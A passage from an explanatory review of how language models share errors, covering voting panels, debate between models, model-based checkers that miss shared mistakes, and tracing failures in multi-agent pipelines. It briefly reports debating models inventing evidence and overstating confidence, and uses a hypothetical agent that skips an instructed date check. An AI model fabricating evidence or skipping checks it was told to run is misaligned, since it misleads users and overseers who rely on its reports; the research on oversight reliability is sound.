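Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, found that the same kind of statistical model closely reproduced how often any given number of 12 language models failed together on a set of medical questions. This result is more favourable than Chen's, but the two are probably compatible. In Chen's data, the prediction was accurate for pairs and became steadily worse as the pool grew, so a pool of 12 should show a smaller discrepancy than one of 67. Turkmen and colleagues also judged the fit across all numbers of failures, while Chen looked only at the rare cases where every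 model failed.

Even this more optimistic model implies that large panels stop improving. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, give the error rate of a majority with an unlimited number of voters as

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √*L*)

where *p* is each voter's accuracy, *L* is the latent correlation and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For voters who are right 80% of the time with *L* = 0.6, the limit is about 14%, compared with 20% for a single voter. A latent correlation of 0.6 is realistic, since Li and Hai measured averages of 0.58 to 0.60 between open models of different families.

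### Multiple choice and lucky guesses

The form of a question can change β substantially. In another of Chen's tests, 52 models answered 130 multiple-choice science questions from GPQA-Diamond. Every question had at least one model that answered it correctly, so β was 0. Chen then removed the answer options and gave the questions to 18 models, with five language models judging the free-text answers. On the 79 questions with complete results, all 18 models failed on 10, so β rose to 0.127.

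Much of this difference could be due to guessing. With four options, even models that guess at random will sometimes pick the right one, and a large pool will nearly always contain a lucky guess. A selector can find that answer only by luck, so a high ceiling on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of the models' knowledge.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option questions. Majority voting scored 0.843, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and the researchers conclude that the models collectively know the answers but voting can't recover them. However, if 15 models guessed independently, at least one would be right on 98.7% of the questions (1 − 0.75¹⁵). The individual models clearly did better than guessing, but the 98.4% figure doesn't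 show that any of them knew the answers the majority got wrong.

Manrique and colleagues attribute the majority's poor result to shared errors, reporting that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Weak models may also have contributed. The 15 models averaged about 0.75, and two scored below 0.6, while each of the top four beat the majority. A vote among the top four would help separate the two explanations.

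All 15 models missed the same five questions, but not always for lack of legal knowledge. One question relied on a document that the models didn't receive, and the researchers judged another ambiguous. A measured β can therefore include errors caused by faults in the test.

### Better models share more errors

Models also share errors outside Colombian law. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. On HELM, a leaderboard run at Stanford, two models that both missed a question chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

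This measure differs from ρ, which describes whether two models miss the same questions. Voting loses the most accuracy when models miss the same questions and also choose the same wrong answers.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on their errors. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. One pair with no publicly known connection, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

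The pattern could have causes other than the best models becoming alike. Strong models get most straightforward questions right, so their remaining errors may come mainly from questions with an especially tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. Kim, Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers the same, although some are closer to correct than others.

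Whatever the cause, the models accurate enough to include in a voting panel are also the ones whose errors overlap most.

### When voting helps

Voting works best when the right answers agree and the wrong ones differ from one another. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time. If its other answers are spread over a dozen wrong values at 5% each, the right answer will win almost any vote over many samples. If it instead gives one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, a vote over many samples will almost always be wrong, and a single sample would be the better choice because it is right 40% of the time.

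Voting among repeated samples from one model tends to settle on that model's most common answer, whether or not it is right. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested this with 13 open models of up to 20 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a single sample was right 34.3% of the time, and at least one of 30 samples was right on 54.4% of the problems. Increasing the number of voters from 2 to 30 raised accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. Across four other tests, the gains were 0.8 to 1.3 points.

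Most of these models had to answer before explaining. The two that reasoned first gained more from voting, improving by 7.2 and 2.8 points as the number of samples rose from 1 to 30. A plausible reason is that mistakes in reasoning can differ between samples, while correct reasoning leads to the same answer. Making Qwen2.5-7B's output more random did not improve its vote. At least one sample was more likely to be right, but the extra variety was spread over wrong answers.

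Kohli found that reasoning had the opposite effect on the nine judges. Asking them to reason step by step raised their mean error correlation from 0.391 to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%. The tasks may explain the difference, since a mathematics problem has countless wrong answers, but the judges had only two wrong labels to choose from, so their errors had little room to differ.

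Mixing models is most promising when they are about equally good. Chen drew on six models with accuracies of 74% to 86.5% on MMLU-Pro, and compared three different models with three samples from the best one. The mixed group scored 2.7 points higher on average and was ahead in all 60 splits of the data. Its advantage on MATH-500 was 2.0 points, which was not statistically significant.

When one model is clearly stronger, even a well-chosen group can lose to it. Fortuna and Bertalanič searched eight models for the best group of five, using half the questions to choose the group and the other half to test it. The chosen groups averaged 83.2%, far above the average of their members but below the 86.8% that gpt-oss-20b scored alone.

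### Choosing the voters and the threshold

Developers who have labelled examples can choose each model for what it adds to the others. Turkmen and colleagues did this for medical questions they had converted to yes-or-no form. They began with the most accurate model, GPT-5-chat, and repeatedly added whichever model provided the most new information about the right answer. They replaced simple majority voting with a rule that estimated the most likely answer for each pattern of votes.

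With five models, this method had an error rate of 16.3%. The five most accurate models together had an error rate of 17.0%, about the same as GPT-5-chat alone, which had 16.9% in one run. Four of those five were OpenAI models, whose errors overlapped heavily. Simply penalising similarity didn't work well either, because it brought in weak models such as GPT-4.1-nano.

The number of votes needed for a decision also matters. In the earlier fraud example, a human reviewed every flagged transfer, so a transfer went through only if all three models approved it. Suppose each model wrongly approves a quarter of fraudulent transfers. All three then approve 1.6% of the fraud (0.25³) if their errors are independent, and 25% if they always err together.

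Li and Hai studied such thresholds with 28 models that cast 174,384 votes on four tasks: checking facts, mathematical solutions, computer code and the truthfulness of answers. They used half the items to estimate each model's error rates and the correlations between models, and the other half to test the resulting thresholds. Their loss score combines wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected items, weighted in various ratios, and rejecting everything scores 100.

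| Rule | Loss |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 60.25 |
| Threshold based on costs, assuming independent errors | 52.50 |
| Threshold based on costs and shared errors | 50.77 |

Most of the improvement came from accounting for the loss from each of the two kinds of mistake. Modelling the correlations reduced the loss by a further 1.73 (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 2.33). These figures compare only voting rules, so they don't show whether any rule beat the best single model.

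Li and Hai also show that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than a split vote. This can happen when models err together more on bad items than on good ones, because full agreement may then come from a shared blind spot. When the panel was three samples from one model, their median latent correlation was 1.00, and taking the majority vote barely reduced the loss.

### Aggregators that write a new answer

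The co-failure ceiling does not apply if the aggregator can write an answer that none of the members gave. In Mixture-of-Agents, several models answer a question and another model combines their answers into a new one, often over several layers. Suppose a user asks for a contract's notice period and the address for sending notice. If one model gets only the notice period right and another only the address, both answers are wrong as a whole, but an aggregator could combine the correct parts.

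An aggregator model that rewrites the members' answers can do worse than any vote. If every member is right, a vote must return the right answer, but the aggregator can still introduce a mistake. It may also adopt a false claim from the answers it reads, a danger whenever models see one another's work.

Self-MoA uses the same procedure but gets all the initial answers by sampling the best model repeatedly. According to Chen, the researchers who proposed it found that it often beat a mixture of different models. They attributed this to a trade-off between quality and diversity, in which mixing helps only if the models are similar in quality. The same trade-off appears in ordinary votes.

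Chen compared a mixture of three models with a Self-MoA baseline of three samples from the best one, and the mixture did better. This doesn't overturn the earlier finding, because Chen deliberately chose models of similar accuracy. Chen also appears to have combined stored answers by a fixed rule, so the result is better evidence about diversity than about how well a model writes a combined answer.

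A fair test of Mixture-of-Agents would also have the aggregator answer alone with the same computing budget. Otherwise, an improvement might come from a strong aggregator that could have answered without help.

### When many organisations use the same model

Shared errors matter even when nobody combines the models' answers. If many employers screen applicants with one model, an applicant it underrates may be rejected by all of them. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, after work by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2021). According to Kim, Garg and colleagues' summary of the theory, employers as a group make worse hires under monoculture because the best applicants are less likely to find a job.

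This can happen even if the shared model is the most accurate one available. Suppose two employers use separate models that each independently miss 20% of strong applicants. Both models miss the same applicant 4% of the time. If the employers switch to a shared model that misses only 15%, each makes fewer mistakes, but the chance that a strong applicant is rejected by both rises from 4% to 15%.

Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated a job market using 20 language models' ratings of real résumés. Each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers had ranked applicants at random, fewer than 1% would have got no interview. When the employers used different language models, about 20% got none. If every employer used the same model, they would all interview the same quarter, leaving 75% with none. Some of the applicants without interviews may have been unsuitable.

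In a second simulation, each employer could hire only one person. The applicants with the highest human ratings were less likely to find a job when every employer used the same model than when employers used different ones, as the theory predicts. But the employers did best when they used each developer's latest model, even though those models' errors overlapped more than those of models chosen at random, because the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity. When every employer used the same model, applicants who found jobs tended to get employers they preferred, because an applicant the model rated highly could choose among several offers.

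## Does discussion or cross-checking between models remove shared errors?

The voters in the previous section never saw one another's answers. Two other remedies for shared errors let models interact. In a discussion, often called multi-agent debate, models read each other's answers and reasoning and then revise their own. This does harm when a model abandons a right answer. In cross-checking, one model judges another's work and the system flags a claim when they disagree, so it misses any mistake that both models accept.

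### Counting losses as well as corrections

Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right on its own. After reading another model's reasoning, it corrects 12 of its 30 wrong answers but changes 7 of its 70 right answers to wrong ones, so its score rises to 75. A discussion that corrected 5 answers and introduced no errors would have given the same score. The change in score is the number of corrections minus the number of new errors, so counting only corrections can make a useless discussion look good.

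As in a chain of agents, the result also depends on how often the model starts out wrong. In the example, the model corrects 40% of its wrong answers and changes 10% of its right ones to wrong ones. The same rates would lower a model that starts at 90% accuracy to 85%, because it has far more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct.

In *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring*, Sakib and Das (2026) counted both kinds of change. Two older models, Phi-3-14B and Gemma-2-9B, answered multiple-choice questions on three subjects. Each revised its answers after seeing both models' reasoning.

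| Subject | Questions | Phi-3 corrected / spoiled | Phi-3 accuracy | Gemma-2 corrected / spoiled | Gemma-2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 58 | 20 / 1 | 60.3% → 93.1% | 5 / 2 | 87.9% → 93.1% |
| Machine learning | 110 | 6 / 2 | 94.5% → 98.2% | 4 / 2 | 95.5% → 97.3% |
| Networking | 98 | 11 / 3 | 83.7% → 91.8% | 5 / 6 | 90.8% → 89.8% |

Phi-3 improved a lot, but mostly by catching up with Gemma-2. Gemma-2 alone answered 245 of the 266 questions correctly, and Phi-3 answered 252 correctly after the exchange, only seven more. Some of that gain could come from having a second attempt, since neither model answered again without seeing the other's reasoning.

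### Why models give up right answers

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that discussion lowered accuracy more often than it raised it. They formed ten groups of three models from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and compared a majority vote on the first answers with a vote after two rounds of discussion. Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 combinations of group and test, including all ten on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. The largest fall was 12.0 percentage points and the largest rise 5.6, though many of the smaller changes were within the margin of error. Accuracy could fall even when stronger models were in the majority, as in the group of two Llama models and the weaker Mistral, which lost 6.8 to 8.2 points on every test.

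Models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. A model was most likely to change a right answer when neither of the other two models agreed with it, which suggests conformity.

Conforming to the majority can be reasonable. Suppose three models answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. If two of them disagree with the third, the third has only a 30% chance of being right and should switch. But if those two always make the same errors as each other, their agreement counts as only one vote, so the third model has a 50% chance of being right and no reason to switch. A model that is right 90% of the time should keep its answer even when two independent 70% models disagree with it, because it still has a 62% chance of being right. Conformity is therefore harmful when a model mistakes a shared error for independent confirmation,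 or gives weaker models as much weight as itself.

The evidence for conformity is suggestive but not conclusive. A model that is right while both others are wrong is probably facing a hard question, and it might have changed its answer on a second attempt anyway. Wynn and colleagues also told the models that only correct answers would earn a payoff, but this did not significantly reduce the harmful changes, and in many cases there were more of them.

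These are small or old models, and newer ones may conform less. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues described earlier, seeing a wrong solution barely affected GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro.

### Voting before or after the discussion

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) give a theoretical reason to expect little from discussion. They represent an agent's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. The agent gives each answer with a probability proportional to its count. After each round, it adds one to the matching count for every answer it reads, including its own.

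Suppose five identical agents each start with a count of 6 for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. On average, three answer correctly and two don't. Adding these answers to each agent's counts gives 9 and 6, which is still 60%. If all five answer correctly, the belief in the right answer rises to 73%, and if only one does, it falls to 47%, but over many discussions the rises and falls cancel out. A process whose expected next value equals its current value is called a martingale. The theorem requires that an agent's belief in the right answer equal the average belief of the agents it reads.

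The proof makes the strong assumption that agents count answers and ignore arguments, so a right answer with a clear derivation counts the same as a wrong answer with a poor one. But the main hope for discussion is that good arguments persuade more than bad ones. The theorem shows that discussion needs this effect in order to work, but leaves open whether discussion does work.

A vote held after discussion can be less accurate than one held before it, even if the average agent gets no worse. Agents that have read each other's answers tend to agree more, so their votes are equivalent to fewer independent votes.

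Five copies of Qwen2.5-7B showed this on arithmetic problems. A single copy was right 81% of the time, and a vote without discussion was right 99%. When every copy read all the others' answers, the vote was right 76% of the time after two rounds and 67% after three. The 67% is low enough that the average copy had probably become worse too, which the theorem doesn't predict.

Choi and colleagues report average scores across seven tests of 72.1% for one copy of the model, 73.8% for the best form of debate and 76.9% for a vote without debate. The arithmetic test accounts for all of voting's lead over debate. On the other six tests, voting averaged 73.2% and the same form of debate averaged 73.4%. With Llama-3.1-8B, however, voting still led by about 2 points when arithmetic was excluded.

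The researchers then tried to make the discussion favour correct answers. In one variant, an agent kept its answer if it matched the previous round's majority. In another, it adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. Both beat ordinary debate, but the best result was 76.3%, slightly below a plain vote. A version that locked in any correct answer reached 83.6%, but it requires knowing the correct answers in advance.

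### Changing what the debaters are asked to do

Discussion may also fail because of the goal it gives the models. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) compared three kinds of debate in which two models look for errors in another model's work. In competitive debate, each model defends an assigned side before a judge. In consensus-seeking debate, the models try to agree. In the researchers' collaborative version, each model supplies evidence the other missed, concedes correct points and states its confidence, and a program checks that the models' quotations match the source.

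Competitive debaters invented evidence and overstated their confidence. Consensus-seeking debaters repeated each other, and the stronger model gave in to the weaker one, so together they scored close to the average of the two. Only the collaborative version had a higher F2 score than the stronger model alone, on average across six pairs. F2 gives more weight to finding errors than to avoiding false alarms.

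This is the best evidence here that discussion can help, and it is consistent with the failure of the payoff prompt. That prompt told models to be right, which did little. The collaborative version also changed what they had to show and had a judge make the decision.

Chen and colleagues also estimate that an ideal judge, one that chose correctly whenever either model was right, would remove 18–77% of the better model's errors. The reduction was larger for pairs of models from different companies. But the decisions were yes-or-no, so pairing a model with a coin toss would remove half its errors by the same measure. The estimate is therefore a poor measure of how much useful knowledge the second model adds.

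### Auditing the point where reasoning diverges

A system can also use the models' reasoning without asking them to revise it. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentAuditor, which replaces the final vote. It splits each agent's reasoning into steps and merges steps with similar meanings to form a tree that branches where the agents disagree. At each branching point, another model, the auditor, is given the shared steps and the next few steps on each branch. The auditor checks facts, arithmetic, logic and assumptions to choose a branch, and continues until it reaches an answer.

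One test question asked how many pizzas to buy for a group. Two of the three agents got it wrong. One added cheese and pepperoni slices together even though the two kinds of pizza were cut into different numbers of slices, and the other counted an extra person. The auditor rejected both agents' reasoning and kept the third agent's answer.

Across four multi-agent frameworks and four tests, AgentAuditor scored about 3.2 points higher than majority voting. The gain was smaller with stronger agents. On the school mathematics test GSM8K, the gain was 3.3 to 4.1 points with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model but only 0.4 to 0.7 with Qwen2.5-7B, which already scored above 92% with voting.

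The auditor also overturns some correct majority answers. On GSM8K, it chose the right answer in 65% of cases where only a minority had it, but chose a wrong answer in 2.7% of cases where the majority was right. At these rates, it beats voting only if cases where only a minority is right are more than about 4% as common as cases where the majority is right.

The clearest comparison with voting used two sets of factual questions, with every method choosing among the same three answers.

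| Method | MuSiQue | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 29.8% | 59.9% |
| A model that judges the full answers | 30.5% | 58.5% |
| AgentAuditor, instructions only | 32.3% | 60.9% |
| AgentAuditor, trained | 34.2% | 63.4% |

The auditor beat majority voting in these tests, but part of its gain came from training on labelled questions from the same collections. Majority voting used no labels. Without training, the auditor's gains were 2.5 and 1.1 points. On roughly 2,400 MuSiQue questions, the trained auditor corrected about 185 of the majority's errors and changed about 80 of its correct answers to wrong ones.

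AgentAuditor could not have corrected most of the majority's errors, because it chooses among the agents' existing answers. In 83.1% of those errors on MuSiQue and 76.2% on TriviaQA, none of the three agents had the right answer. The co-failure ceiling therefore applies to AgentAuditor as it does to a vote.

### When two models accept the same false claim

A check at any point in a chain is useful only if the checker tends to be right when the first model is wrong. False agreement means two models accept the same false claim, so neither objects.

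Consider only false claims, and let *e*₁ and *e*₂ be the shares that each model wrongly accepts. If the errors were independent, both models would accept a false claim with probability *e*₁*e*₂. Otherwise, the covariance of their errors must be added. This is the error correlation ρ multiplied by the two standard deviations, so

false agreement = *e*₁*e*₂ + ρ√[*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)*e*₂(1 − *e*₂)]

Two models can't both be wrong more often than the more accurate one is wrong, so the rate of false agreement can't exceed the smaller error rate. With error rates of 10% and 5%, false agreement is 0.5% if the errors are independent and at most 5% however they are correlated.

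| Error correlation ρ | False agreement | Share of the better model's errors exposed by disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 77% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.69 (the maximum here) | 5.0% | 0% |

A moderate correlation of 0.3 thus makes silent errors five times as common as independence would suggest, although neither model's accuracy has changed.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured these quantities for 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, on five datasets of true and false claims. They read each model's verdict both from its yes-or-no answer and from a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity to predict whether a claim is true.

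When both methods were set to accept the same share of claims, two models' answers falsely agreed on 13.3% of false claims, while their probes falsely agreed on 9.1%. The improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy. The part of false agreement expected from independent errors fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the part due to correlation barely changed, from 4.0% to 3.7%.

### A minimum that needs no answer key

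Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues avoid this by pairing claims so that exactly one of each pair is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so if two models each accept both, they share an error. The share of pairs on which this happens is the consistency floor, and false agreement can't be lower.

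Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those 10 they also both accept the true claim. False agreement is then 10%, and the floor is 6%.

In the other 4 pairs, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. When both do this, their answers are consistent and look the same as agreement on the truth. Without extra assumptions, no analysis of unlabelled answers can distinguish this shared error from correct agreement, because the same answers would be correct if the other claim in the pair were the true one.

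How much the floor catches depends on the kind of mistakes the models make. On the four datasets where the researchers could build pairs, it caught 71–98% of false agreement between the models' answers, partly because many models tended to say yes to everything. Adjusting for this tendency lowered the range to 30–78%. With one type of probe on BoolQ, a set of questions about short passages, the floor caught only 5%, and in 73% of cases both probes had reversed the pair.

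Those probes had been trained on both claims of each pair, which encourages consistent answers. Training a model for consistency could lower the floor without removing any shared errors, so a low floor can mean either that two models share few errors or only that they rarely contradict themselves. The guarantee also fails if a badly written pair contains two true claims or two false ones.

Reviewers can look for errors below the floor by starting with the claims that the models accepted least confidently. With one type of probe, 23% of the least confident tenth of jointly accepted claims contained errors, compared with 10% of a random selection. This method needs no labels beyond those used to train the probes. A detector trained specifically to find false agreement worked well on familiar data but much worse on new datasets.

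### Does a checker from another family help?

Developers often choose a checker from a different model family, hoping it will make different mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues found that such a checker's mistakes were somewhat less correlated with those of the model it checked, but false agreement hardly changed.

| Type of probe | ρ, same family | ρ, different families | False agreement, same family | False agreement, different families |
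|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based on class averages | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic regression | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

To see why from the formula, suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. Lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces false agreement from 9.8% to 8.2%. Even at zero correlation it would be 4%, because the models would sometimes be wrong together by chance. If the checker from the other family is also less accurate and accepts 25% of false claims, false agreement at ρ = 0.26 is 9.5%, which removes almost all the benefit.

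Two of the five families had only one model each, so those models appeared only in mixed-family pairs. They were also less accurate than average, which affected the comparison. Without them, mixing families made no difference to false agreement with logistic probes and reduced it by about one point with the other type of probe. That reduction was not statistically significant when the researchers compared only models of similar size.

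This seems to conflict with the finding by Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, that similarity between models matters a great deal. They gave nine models other models' free-text answers to 8,707 difficult questions and had them judge the answers without an answer key. They measured similarity separately, on multiple-choice versions of the questions, as the agreement between two models beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. Two wrong answers counted as agreement only if they were the same.

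Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B correct, but only 67% of answers from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% on the multiple-choice versions and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

The two studies are compatible because family is only a rough guide to similarity. Goel and colleagues measured similarity directly across 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Kim, Garg and colleagues' study in the previous section found a similar pattern. A checker from another company may therefore still share many of a strong model's errors.

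The studies also measured different outcomes. A judge gives a higher average score when it wrongly accepts more bad answers, but also when it recognises more good ones, so a higher score for a similar model isn't a direct measure of false agreement. Goel and colleagues caution that their results are correlations. Gorbett and colleagues used claims from fixed datasets, and errors may overlap more when one model checks text that another wrote.

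False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, a much wider gap than the one between same-family and mixed pairs. Developers therefore do better to test candidate checkers on labelled examples of the work they will check than to choose them by model family. If the first model accepts 20% of false claims, a same-family checker that accepts 10% leaves 6.3% of all false claims undetected when the correlation between the two models' errors (ρ) is 0.36. A checker from another family that accepts 20% leaves 8.2% undetected, even though its errors are less correlated with the first model's (ρ = 0.26).

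## How can a failure be traced to the component or handoff that caused it?

A checker that flags a claim shows that something is wrong but not where the error began. Ordinary software often stops with an error message at the faulty line. But an agent can carry on after a bad decision, and *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that the consequences may appear only many steps later. In Singh and Pawar's chain, for example, a false cost figure could end up as a remark about supply chains.

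Failure attribution means finding the component and step that caused a run to fail. The strongest evidence comes from changing the suspected cause and running the system again. Reading the trace takes less effort, but the reader has to guess what the change would have done.

### One failure with two possible causes

Suppose a contract's deadline is 3 March, but the agent that reads the contract reports 8 March. The agent that enters dates in the calendar has a copy of the contract and has been told to check every date against it. It skips the check and enters 8 March, and the client misses the deadline.

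This failure needed both faults. If the reading agent had reported the right date, skipping the check would have done no harm. If the calendar agent had made the check, it would have caught the wrong date. Correcting either agent would have saved the run, so "the cause" depends on the definition:

| Definition of the cause | Agent at fault |
|---|---|
| Any error whose correction would have saved the run | Both |
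| The earliest such error | Reading agent |
| The last such error | Calendar agent |
| A breach of specification, if the reading agent may misread 5% of dates | Calendar agent |

Assigning percentages of blame doesn't help much either. Suppose the reading agent misreads 4% of dates and the calendar agent misses a quarter of those errors, so 1% of dates end up wrong. Making either agent perfect would prevent all of these failures. Each is therefore responsible for 100% of them, and a developer might as well repair whichever is easier to fix.

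Now suppose the contract has two deadlines. The reading agent gets one wrong, and the calendar agent enters the other in the wrong month, so correcting either agent alone still leaves the calendar wrong. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) define a decisive error as one whose correction turns failure into success, and they choose the earliest if there are several. Their definition also assumes that later actions are adjusted to be correct. Under that assumption, the reading agent made the decisive error. If the calendar agent still enters the wrong month, this run has no decisive error.

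### Repairing one component at a time

*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) uses the blender caption described earlier to raise the question of which component a team with a limited budget should improve first. Nushi and colleagues had already found a way to answer this for their captioning system by having people simulate better components. Crowd workers corrected the detector's word lists, removed implausible or badly written captions from the language model's output, or picked the best of the reranker's top ten captions. The system then continued from the corrected output, and workers rated the final captions for 1,000 images.

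| Component repaired | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The system's designers had expected the detector to matter most, but repairing the reranker helped more. The full set of repairs cost $1,850.

The three separate gains add up to 27.5 percentage points, close to the 29.1 points from repairing everything, so on average the components interacted little. In the contract example, the separate gains would add up to twice the joint gain. There was still some interaction, though. Correcting only the verbs in the detector's lists slightly lowered the share of satisfactory captions, to 57.1%, because the language model could not always build a sensible sentence from them and produced, for example, "A woman holding an office".

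Replacing a stage with a nearly perfect one shows the most that a repair could achieve, which may be far more than any real improvement would. *BrowseComp-Plus* replaced search in this way by giving models all the evidence. The method can also separate an agent's own errors from those it inherits. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) summarises an experiment in which coding agents tried to fix a series of bugs in the same software. They fixed 58.9% when each bug came with correct surrounding code, but 36.5% when they worked with the code left by earlier fixes.

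### Changing one message and replaying the run

Stage replacement describes a system's average behaviour. To explain one failed run, a developer can return to a saved point in it, change one message and let the system continue.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that blaming an agent's failure on something in its history requires a test that restores the same situation and changes only the suspected cause, or an estimation method validated by such tests. A person or model reading a transcript can't tell whether an earlier event caused the failure or merely came before it. The tester might repair an error, insert one, replace a passage with neutral text of the same length, or keep the words and change their apparent source.

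Changing a claim's apparent source is especially relevant to handoffs. In one experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, models read the same wrong claims either as their own earlier thoughts or as messages from a user, a tool or memory. They explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often when these seemed to come from elsewhere.

Fault injection, which Yu and colleagues used to fit REPA's predictions, shows what damage an error can do, but not whether that error caused a particular past failure.

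A replay is informative only if it starts from the same situation as the original run, and this is easy to get wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random and a fixed program chose the actions. They started five copies from each saved state. The five always agreed with one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states omitted the position in the random number sequence that determined which tool calls failed. Once the researchers saved that position too, every copy matched the original.

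Comparing the copies only with each other or comparing their final results would have missed this problem, because the final results were the same in every case. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found several methods that replay agents' runs, but none that reported how closely its replays matched the original.

Even a faithful replay can turn out differently because the models' outputs vary from run to run, and developers can't always remove that variation. Suppose a failed run would succeed 30% of the time if repeated unchanged. If a developer corrects four steps that didn't cause the failure, one at a time, and replays each version once, there is a 76% chance that at least one correction will seem to fix the run (1 − 0.7⁴). Developers can guard against this by replaying the changed and unchanged versions many times and comparing their success rates.

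A replay also has to account for state outside the messages. If the calendar already contains the wrong date, correcting only the message tests a situation that would never have arisen. To measure the error's full effect, the replay has to start before the error or restore the calendar as well as correct the message.

### Reading the trace afterwards

Most attribution relies on reading the logs of failed runs, as MAST does. Zhang and colleagues built the best-known test of this approach, Who&When, in which a judge must name the agent and the step responsible for a failure. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Magentic-One, a hand-built team, produced 58 of these runs, with up to 130 steps each. Automatically generated teams produced the other 126, with at most ten steps each.

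Three experts divided the logs among themselves. For each run, they recorded the responsible agent, the decisive step, the reason and whether they were sure. They were unsure about 15–30% of their labels, discussed those until everyone agreed, and then checked one another's work. The labelling took about 84 hours. A decisive error is defined by what would have happened if it had been corrected, but the experts judged this from the logs without rerunning anything.

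Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o read each log in one of three ways: all at once, one step at a time, or by repeatedly choosing the half it thought contained the mistake. GPT-4o named the correct agent most often when it read the whole log at once (53.5%) and the correct step most often when it read one step at a time (14.2%). Both figures are averages over the two groups of runs, with and without the correct answer to the task. Random guessing would average about 21% for the agent and 12% for the step, so even the best method barely beat chance at finding the step.

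A rough location can still be useful to a developer. On the Magentic-One runs, the judge that read everything at once came within five steps of the labelled error 43.1% of the time. All three methods also correctly identified the Magentic-One agent most often responsible across the whole set, though they were often wrong about individual runs.

### Has the gap between agent and step closed?

Two methods from October 2026 do much better on Who&When. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, which starts from the step where the failure became visible and traces backwards through the steps that supplied information to it. It then labels where errors entered, spread or disappeared, and checks separately for agents stuck in a loop. This leaves at most four candidates, and a model judges which correction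 would have prevented the failure.

*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) examines the handoffs. For each decision, it picks up to two earlier messages that the decision probably relied on. A model called Jev then judges whether the agent used them faithfully, misread them, passed on an existing error or repaired one. In one run, a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the wrong pair went into the final answer. A record of which step read which output would show that the two steps were connected, but not that the second misread the first.

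The table gives accuracy when the judge does not have the correct answer to the task.

| Method | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One | Agent, generated teams | Step, generated teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| GPT-4o, whole log (2025) | 53.4% | 3.5% | 51.1% | 13.5% |
| EMFA (2026) | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| BLADE (2026) | 58.6% | 31.0% | 66.7% | 54.0% |

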